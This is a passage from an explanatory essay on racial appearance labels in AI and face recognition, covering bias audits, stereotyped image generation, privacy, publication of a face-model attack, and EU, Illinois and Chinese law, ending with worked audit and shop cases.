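Llama-3.2-Vision, a model from 2024, almost never declined to judge. It also had the smallest difference between groups, because a model that guesses about nearly everyone can't differ much between groups on this measure. The measure also ignores which answer the model gives, so a model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would score a difference of zero.

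A small gap between groups' rates of harmful answers can also mislead. If a model labels 0.1% of one group and 0.3% of another as suspects, the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, but the model labels people in the second group as suspects three times as often. An auditor should therefore report each group's rate as well as the gap.

Caution also has a downside. GPT-5.2 rarely guessed, but it answered only 77.1% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly. Unsupported guesses can explain at most 6.9 percentage points of the shortfall, so most of its mistakes were on questions that did supply the facts. The large differences between models suggest that developers can greatly reduce unsupported judgements, but a test that rewards only refusals would favour a model that never answers, even when the question supplies the facts.

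A model that refuses to answer a question can still draw on the same stereotype when it makes a picture. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to alter 1,002 AI-generated faces. Each request named a race (Hispanic, Black, White or Asian) and a sexual orientation (gay or straight), which made 8,016 requests per model. After up to five attempts at each request, Google's model had refused five requests and OpenAI's had refused about 24%.

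When the researchers instead showed the models a face and asked whether the person was gay, both consistently refused to answer. Yet classifiers could tell the altered "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88% accuracy, compared with about 50% for two sets made with the same instruction. The models also complied with more than 97% of requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record, and classifiers could usually tell those pictures apart too.

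Classifiers separated the "Hispanic" faces from the "White" ones with 99.8% accuracy, but this is less surprising because the instruction had asked for a visible difference. The models' consistent depiction of criminals is more worrying. The stereotypes also carried over into text. When the researchers asked for character sketches based on the altered pictures, without mentioning the instruction, men in the "gay" pictures were more likely to be described as jewellery designers or fashion stylists.

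Neither study shows that labelling race causes judgements of character. The models in *FairLens* judged people without first being asked to identify their race, and Datta and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without race labels. Withholding race labels from researchers would probably not have prevented either result. Khazaie and colleagues needed such labels to check whether the models treated racial groups differently.

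### The case for labelling

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial gender classifiers made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If 5% of a test set had the higher error rate and everyone else the lower one, the overall error rate would be about 2.5%, which many buyers would accept. The researchers could find the gap only because they had sorted the faces into groups.

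They sorted by skin type and gender, not race, so their result doesn't prove that every audit needs racial labels. But the same reasoning applies to any group that might be treated worse, including groups that can't be told apart by skin tone.

Racial appearance is also what many people respond to when they discriminate, like the shop guard in the earlier example. Stopping researchers from recording race will not make the guard treat Black customers more fairly or make a company's product work better for them, and without labels both problems are harder to prove.

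Labels can reveal problems in training data as well as in finished products. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used about 200 million machine-labelled pictures of people to examine the web images on which several popular models were trained. It found that men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, were linked with crime-related content more often than expected. Measuring this link for race across the whole collection required labelling it. The labels are often wrong for individuals, but the finding concerns averages over millions of people.

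This is a strong case for measuring groups, but a much weaker one for telling a shop, an employer or the police what race a particular person appears to be. Some systems also remain unjustified even after an audit improves them. Equal error rates for Uyghur and Han faces would not make ethnicity detection acceptable, because the system's purpose is to treat the two groups differently.

### Privacy and being represented in tests

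Bias tests need photographs of the people a system might fail, but those people may have good reasons to stay out of a dataset. Alice Xiang, who led Sony's FHIBE project, describes this conflict in *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-Seen"*, a 2022 law review article. People who are "unseen", meaning absent from the data that developers use, can still be "mis-seen" when the finished system is used on them. Police, for example, have used face recognition on people of colour even though it worked less well for them.

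Reducing that risk usually requires many varied photographs of people from the affected groups, and collecting them takes away some of those people's privacy. Xiang points out that banning face recognition in policing can avoid this conflict there, but computer vision has many other uses. Few people would want to ban pedestrian detectors in cars, for example, and staying out of the test data does not help a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

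Being represented in a dataset doesn't always benefit people. The US Treasury says that CloudWalk and the government of Zimbabwe agreed in 2018 to set up a mass surveillance network. The agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from the network to CloudWalk in China, so that the company could improve how its software recognised people based on skin pigmentation. Zimbabweans became better represented in the data, but they had no say in it, and it may have made surveillance of them more effective.

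The kind of consent Sony obtained for FHIBE resolves part of the conflict. It protects the people in the test, but not strangers whom a company later watches with a system that the test helped to improve.

### Whether publishing an attack does more good than harm

Struppek and colleagues faced a similar choice when they developed an attack showing that face recognition models can leak racial appearance. They acknowledge that someone could misuse it, but say the benefits "outweigh any possible concerns" because a warning gives companies time to develop defences. They also published their code.

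The warning is useful because the attack relies on the scores a model gives for each person, and an operator who learns about it can stop showing those scores to users. The researchers also hope that users will keep the risk of leaks in mind, but people enrolled in the system have fewer options. A tenant who needs face recognition to enter the building can't inspect the model or change what it reveals.

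The added risk also seems small, because an attacker who knows the enrolled people's identities can often learn their racial appearance more easily from a photograph. Publishing the method was therefore probably justified. But the researchers neither estimate the harm nor test a defence against it, so the phrase "any possible concerns" is broader than their evidence supports.

The arguments for and against publishing the code are more evenly balanced. Other researchers can use it to test defences and to check the results, which matters because the reported success rate depends on uncertain labels. It also saves an attacker work, although a skilled one could rebuild the attack from the paper and publicly available image generators. The benefit is greater if researchers develop a defence, which the paper leaves to later work.

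### An audit, a public file and a live camera

How much harm a classifier does can vary widely depending on who uses its labels. The table compares an audit that publishes only group totals, a downloadable file of celebrities' names with a racial label for each, and a camera system that labels passers-by.

| | One-off audit | Public file of celebrities | Live camera system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One collection, labelled once | Thousands of people | Everyone who passes, every day |
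| Identifiability | Low, unless a group is tiny | Complete | High, since the person is there to be stopped |
| Consent | Usually none for scraped photographs | Usually none for the label | None, and people may be unable to avoid the camera |
| Reversibility | Researchers can delete the labels | The publisher can't recall copies | The operator can switch it off but can't undo a detention |

The audit is the easiest to defend because nobody needs to make a decision about any person in the photographs, and the researchers can delete the individual labels once they have calculated the totals. The people photographed usually haven't agreed to it, though. If the researchers publish the labels with names, they create a public file of named people and their racial labels, even if they only meant to let others check their results.

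The file may reveal little about a famous actor that the public doesn't already know. It could still spread a mistake, or lead readers to treat an annotator's impression as the actor's own identity. The risks are greater for less famous people. Strangers could also use the file to train a new classifier, and the publisher couldn't control where they used it.

The live system does the most harm because it labels a person whom someone can immediately follow, question or exclude. Adding face recognition increases the harm, since the operator can then add the label to a record of where that person has been.

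A live system can affect one racial group more than others without predicting race. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) criticises Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration agents use to scan people's faces and search for them in government databases. The app identifies people but doesn't label their race. An auditor would still need to know the race of the people scanned to find out whether agents scan Black people more often, or whether the app misidentifies them more often.

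## Deciding whether labelling is lawful and what to release

In the European Union, a camera that assigns racial labels to passers-by is almost certainly illegal, but an audit can be lawful if the auditor handles the photographs and labels properly. Researchers should settle the legal question before planning a release, because one of the legal grounds for making racial labels forbids sharing them.

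### The EU ban on inferring race

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some systems that infer race from bodily data since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, divide the ban in Article 5(1)(g) into five conditions. It applies only when all five hold:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
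2. The system does biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It relies on their biometric data, such as images of their faces.
5. Its aim is to deduce or infer their race or another listed trait, such as religious belief or sexual orientation.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban doesn't cover annotators who label photographs by eye, because they aren't an AI system, but data protection law still applies to their labels.

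I doubt a vendor could avoid the ban by arguing that its software records only how people look, not their race. The Commission justifies the ban with the example of a person refused a service "because somebody is considered to be of a certain race", which is a matter of appearance.

Saying that a system only counts people and doesn't identify them is also a weak defence. The guidelines list "attribute estimation", which includes counting people by ethnicity from their faces, as an example of categorising individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* presents the same example as outside the ban, which seems to be a misreading. The exception covers systems that categorise a whole group without looking at individuals, but a face classifier labels each face before anyone adds up the totals.

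The guidelines say that sorting people by skin colour is not prohibited. A company could try to use skin colour as a substitute for race, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how the ban treats systems designed to get similar results without inferring a listed trait. The FFHQ figures showed that skin colour is a poor substitute for race.

The line between race and ethnic origin is also unclear. The ban mentions race but not ethnic origin. Draft Commission guidance treats categorisation by ethnic origin as high-risk, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, which implies that some of it is legal. A vendor could therefore claim that "Latino" or "Uyghur" is an ethnic label, although FairFace treats Latino as a race.

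### The exemption for labelling datasets

The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". The European Commission says developers may need such labels to check that their data represent all demographic groups, for example so that a hiring algorithm doesn't learn to favour one ethnic group.

The words "lawfully acquired" are difficult to apply. Article 5(1)(e) separately bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. This ban probably doesn't cover FFHQ or CelebA. Both are older than the ban, and the guidelines exclude existing databases that nobody expands by such scraping. The guidelines also exclude systems that collect faces to train generators of fictitious people.

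But the guidelines add that older databases must still comply with data protection law. Nobody obtained explicit consent from the people in FFHQ, so a European auditor can't assume that the dataset was lawfully acquired.

Academic researchers can also argue that the AI Act exempts their systems, because it doesn't cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university team that trains a race classifier for one study may qualify, but a company that uses the same classifier to sort customers would not. The exemption doesn't affect data protection law.

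### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left its ban on inferring race unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments came into force.

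One change postpones the requirements for high-risk biometric categorisation systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that most systems exempted from a ban will be high-risk, so a company that sells a race classifier for checking datasets should expect to have to comply. The draft also stresses that high-risk status doesn't make a system lawful under other laws.

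The other change matters more to auditors. Previously, the AI Act let only the providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to organisations that provide or use other AI systems and models. They may do so only where strictly necessary, and under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
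- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and they have a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

An auditor who relies on Article 4a therefore can't publish individual racial labels or send them to other researchers. It is less clear whether crowd workers count as "other parties" when they see the photographs and supply the labels. Using employees, or contractors bound by confidentiality agreements, would be safer.

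Article 4a may also not cover independent academics, because it applies only to providers and "deployers", meaning those who use a system professionally. An academic who downloads a face generator and runs it for an audit may count as a deployer, but one who only studies its training data probably doesn't.

### When a face or a label is sensitive data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with a basis in EU or national law. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, as well as biometric data used to identify a specific person.

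Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows someone to identify the person. The European Commission points out that the AI Act's definition is broader because it does not require that the processing allow identification. A program that computes someone's race from a photograph without identifying them may therefore use biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

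The resulting label can be sensitive anyway. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing that reveals special-category information counts as processing sensitive data, even if the information is wrong. A label can therefore still fall under Article 9 when the classifier gets it wrong. Taken literally, the ruling might make nearly every photograph of a face sensitive, but the GDPR's preamble says that photographs should not always be treated that way.

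| Material | Is it special-category data? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph of a face | Usually not, though the boundary is disputed |
| A template used to recognise someone | Yes |
| A racial label attached to a real person's photograph | Very probably, even if the label is wrong |
| The share of a large sample labelled Black | No, unless it reveals something about an identifiable person |
| A racial label for a computer-generated face | Normally not, unless the face resembles a real person |

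Consent can make processing lawful under the GDPR, but the AI Act's ban on inferring race has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum wants more guidance on cases the GDPR would allow and the AI Act prohibits. Until that guidance arrives, a company should assume it has to obey both laws.

The EU is also discussing changes to the GDPR. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The changes are not yet law, so the existing Article 9 still applies.

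### Illinois and the IBM lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get a person's written release before collecting a scan of that person's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. The law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs and "demographic data", so a racial label is probably not covered, though the measurements a program takes from the face might be.

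IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset shows the legal risk. In 2019, IBM released annotations for about a million Flickr photographs to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The annotations covered distances between facial features, skin colour, and estimated age and gender, but not race. Two Illinois residents whose photographs were included sued IBM in 2020, and a federal judge in Chicago let most of their claims go ahead.

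They also sued companies that had downloaded the dataset. In October 2022, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in favour of Microsoft and Amazon because their conduct had not taken place primarily in Illinois. The judge didn't decide whether the same conduct would have been legal inside the state. People who create a dataset can therefore be sued even if they have good intentions and include no racial labels, and so can people who only download it.

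This may be why Sony excluded residents of Illinois from FHIBE. Hutiri and Hoag list California, Texas and Washington as the other excluded states. Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws.

### China's rules

China's current rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for using face recognition, and if they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately from consent to anything else. They may install face recognition equipment in public places only if public security requires it. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms.

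A 2023 draft of China's face recognition rules would have banned most uses of the technology to analyse people's race, ethnicity or religion, but the final rules left out this ban. The final rules define face recognition as technology that identifies an individual, so they may not cover a system that labels strangers as Uyghur without identifying them. China's general law on personal information still applies to such a system.

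### What companies offer and allow

A few companies say they have withdrawn ethnicity detection. Hikvision is one, though its claim is in doubt. Alibaba said in December 2020 that it had removed ethnic tags from its products.

Some better-known withdrawals concerned traits other than race. In 2020, Google's image-labelling service stopped labelling people as men or women. In 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotion, gender, age and several other attributes, not including race. Neither decision is evidence that a company once sold race prediction and then stopped.

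Terms of use matter more now that users can ask a chatbot for a racial label instead of needing a specialised product. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying individuals by their biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 is narrower and lists using biometrics without legally required consent as an example of a violation.

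Labelling generated faces with Gemini, as one study described earlier did, is easier to reconcile with such terms than labelling photographs of real people. Providers often revise their policies, so researchers should save a copy of the version in force when they label the faces.

### Totals, labels on request or public labels

Even when labelling is lawful, researchers still have to decide who else should get the labels. The options differ in what other researchers can check and in what can go wrong.

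| Release | What others can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and confusion matrices | The calculations and corrections for labelling errors | A very small group may expose someone |
| Individual labels on request | Agreement within any subgroup, and individual mistakes | A recipient may pass the labels on |
| Public individual labels | The same, by anyone | The publisher can't recall copies |
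| Public classifier | Its performance on new faces | Anyone can use it on strangers |

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* makes its code public but considers requests for its labels and classifier only from people who acknowledge the ethical concerns. The paper also blurs the faces in its example photographs and replaces the people in one diagram with AI-generated versions.

This seems a sensible compromise for about 200 million labels on people who never agreed to them, but an acknowledgement is a weak safeguard. A stronger agreement would name the recipient's institution and purpose, set a date for deleting the labels, and prohibit identifying people or sharing the labels. Because the code is public, a well-equipped team could train a similar classifier, so the restriction mostly deters casual misuse.

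For scraped photographs, I would normally publish only totals and offer individual labels on request, if the legal basis for making the labels allows that. Researchers can publish every annotator's vote when the faces are computer-generated or the people photographed have agreed. Releasing a classifier publicly needs the strongest justification, because it can label people who were never in the dataset.

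Even totals can reveal a person's label. Suppose a researcher reports that 40 of 1,000 people have the label "Black". One person then withdraws, and the updated report says 39 of 999. Anyone who knows who withdrew can compare the two reports and learn that person's label. Researchers can avoid this by updating the figures only after several withdrawals and by combining very small groups.

### What the documentation must say

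Later users need enough information to decide whether the labels suit their purpose. Most of the examples in this table come from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

| What to document | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the categories came from | Three earlier datasets, whose lists mixed race with ethnicity |
| Who made the labels | Three AI models labelled the training images, a classifier labelled the full collection, and two people checked a sample |
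| Agreement | A kappa of 0.654 between the two people |
| Discarded faces | 77 million of the 277 million detected people, because their part of the image was less than 30 pixels wide or high |
| Errors by group | Confusion matrices for the classifier and for the two people |
| Permitted uses | Statistics about the dataset, not conclusions about individuals |
| How to withdraw | FHIBE participants can ask Sony to remove their images |

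These details matter because the 30-pixel limit removed 28% of the people the detector had found. The researchers chose that limit because automatic gender labels became unreliable below it, and labelling race may require a larger image. If the racial mix of small figures in crowd scenes differs from that of people in portraits, the limit also changed the dataset's apparent make-up.

The datasheet for FHIBE is a good model for documenting where each label came from. Hutiri and Hoag separate what participants reported from what annotators added and what the camera recorded. Each annotator has a code number, so users can link labels to the annotator's self-reported age and ancestry without learning the annotator's name. The most sensitive details, such as disability and pregnancy, appear only as totals. Hutiri and Hoag also state that re-identification is banned, but acknowledge that anonymity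 can't be guaranteed.

Withdrawal is harder for scraped datasets. LAION distributes links instead of pictures, so deleting a photograph from the web keeps it out of later downloads, but existing copies and labels remain. Someone who adds racial labels to such a dataset should provide a contact address, delete a person's label on request, and tell everyone who received the labels to do the same.

### An audit of a face generator trained on FFHQ

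Racial appearance labels suit an audit of whether a generator produces fewer Black faces than its training data contain, because a generated face has an appearance but no identity. Labelling these faces carries little legal risk, since the AI Act's ban concerns real people and the GDPR normally doesn't apply to invented ones. The exception is a generated face that closely copies a training photograph. The auditor should remove such faces and report them separately.

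The comparison with FFHQ is riskier because it involves labels for real people. The auditor should first check whether published totals are enough. Maluleke and colleagues have already published shares for white, Black and neither, so an auditor who needs only those categories can label the generated faces using the same instructions, without labelling FFHQ again.

If 2% of 1,000 generated faces received the label "Black", compared with 4% of the 1,000 FFHQ faces, the difference would be 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That would be reasonable evidence of a shortage if both groups of annotators applied the categories the same way.

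An auditor who needs finer categories would have to label a new FFHQ sample. About 180 of every 1,000 faces belong to children, according to the age labels that Harvey reproduces. I would leave children out of both samples and say so. In the EU, the auditor should also get legal advice on whether FFHQ was lawfully acquired and whether Article 4a or a research exception applies.

The auditor should label the generated faces, with at least three annotators for each, and label FFHQ only if the published totals don't answer the question. The auditor can publish every vote on the generated faces, but should release only totals for FFHQ and delete the individual labels after checking them.

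### A privacy test of a face recognition model

A privacy researcher who wants to repeat the attack by Struppek and colleagues has to label real people, because the test is whether the attack gets each person's label right. The researcher also has to decide whether the attack is meant to reveal appearance or identity, because that determines who can supply the reference labels.

The AI Act's exemption for labelling datasets may cover the reference labels. It fits the attack less well, because the attack infers the race of people enrolled in a model instead of labelling a dataset. The exemption for scientific research fits the attack better, if the researcher builds the attack only for the study.

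Article 4a probably doesn't help, because it allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, not to measure privacy leaks. Under the GDPR, the researcher would need the volunteers' explicit consent or a research exception in EU or national law. The exception for information that people have clearly made public may also apply to celebrities who have spoken publicly about their race. It is much harder to justify using that exception for an annotator's impression of a celebrity who has never discussed their race.

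Volunteers would be the best choice, but they are expensive. At FHIBE's collection cost of about $30 an image, replacing the 11,265 photographs in the original experiment would cost about $338,000. A test with 100 volunteers and 20 photographs each would cost about $60,000, but its result would be less precise. FHIBE itself can't be used because its terms forbid using it to infer race.

After a legal and ethical review, I would approve a test on a model the researcher has trained. The test should use volunteers if the budget allows and CelebA otherwise. I would not approve a test on a working entry system without the consent of the people enrolled in it. At least three annotators should label each person without seeing the attack's answer. The published results should include the confusion matrix but no list of individuals and their labels. Other researchers could request the labels to check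 the score, if the review allows it.

### A shop that wants to record customers' race

In the third case, a shop wants its cameras to estimate the race of everyone who enters, so it can choose which products to display. In the EU, this appears to meet all five conditions of the ban. The shop would use an AI system that sorts people individually, by their faces, to infer race. Storing only daily totals wouldn't change that, because the system would still have to label each customer.

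The shop might save the footage first and call the labelling an analysis of a dataset. I don't think this would work, because the exemption requires lawfully acquired data, and a shop that records people for security can't freely reuse the footage for marketing. The shop might also say that it wants to know customers' ethnic origin, not their race. This is the most uncertain part of the case, but the labels would still be sensitive data under the GDPR, and walking past a sign at the door is not explicit consent.

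The decision is not to label the shop's customers. In Illinois, the shop would also risk lawsuits if its software scanned their face geometry without written releases. I would decide the same way even where no law prohibits labelling, because customers can't easily avoid the cameras and staff could use the labels to decide whom to follow.

The shop can instead learn what it needs from sales records, which show what people buy, and from a voluntary, anonymous survey that asks customers how they identify. Estimating age or gender would raise fewer problems under the AI Act. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Commission's draft guidelines don't treat such estimates as high-risk, although the GDPR would still apply.

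If the shop instead suspects that its guards follow Black customers more than others, racial appearance is the right thing to measure, but the shop doesn't need live labels. It could ask independent researchers to label by eye a random sample of recorded stops and a comparison sample of customers, report the totals, and delete the labels. The AI Act's ban wouldn't apply because no AI system would infer anyone's race. The researchers would still need a lawful basis under the GDPR, which they should confirm before anyone opens the footage.
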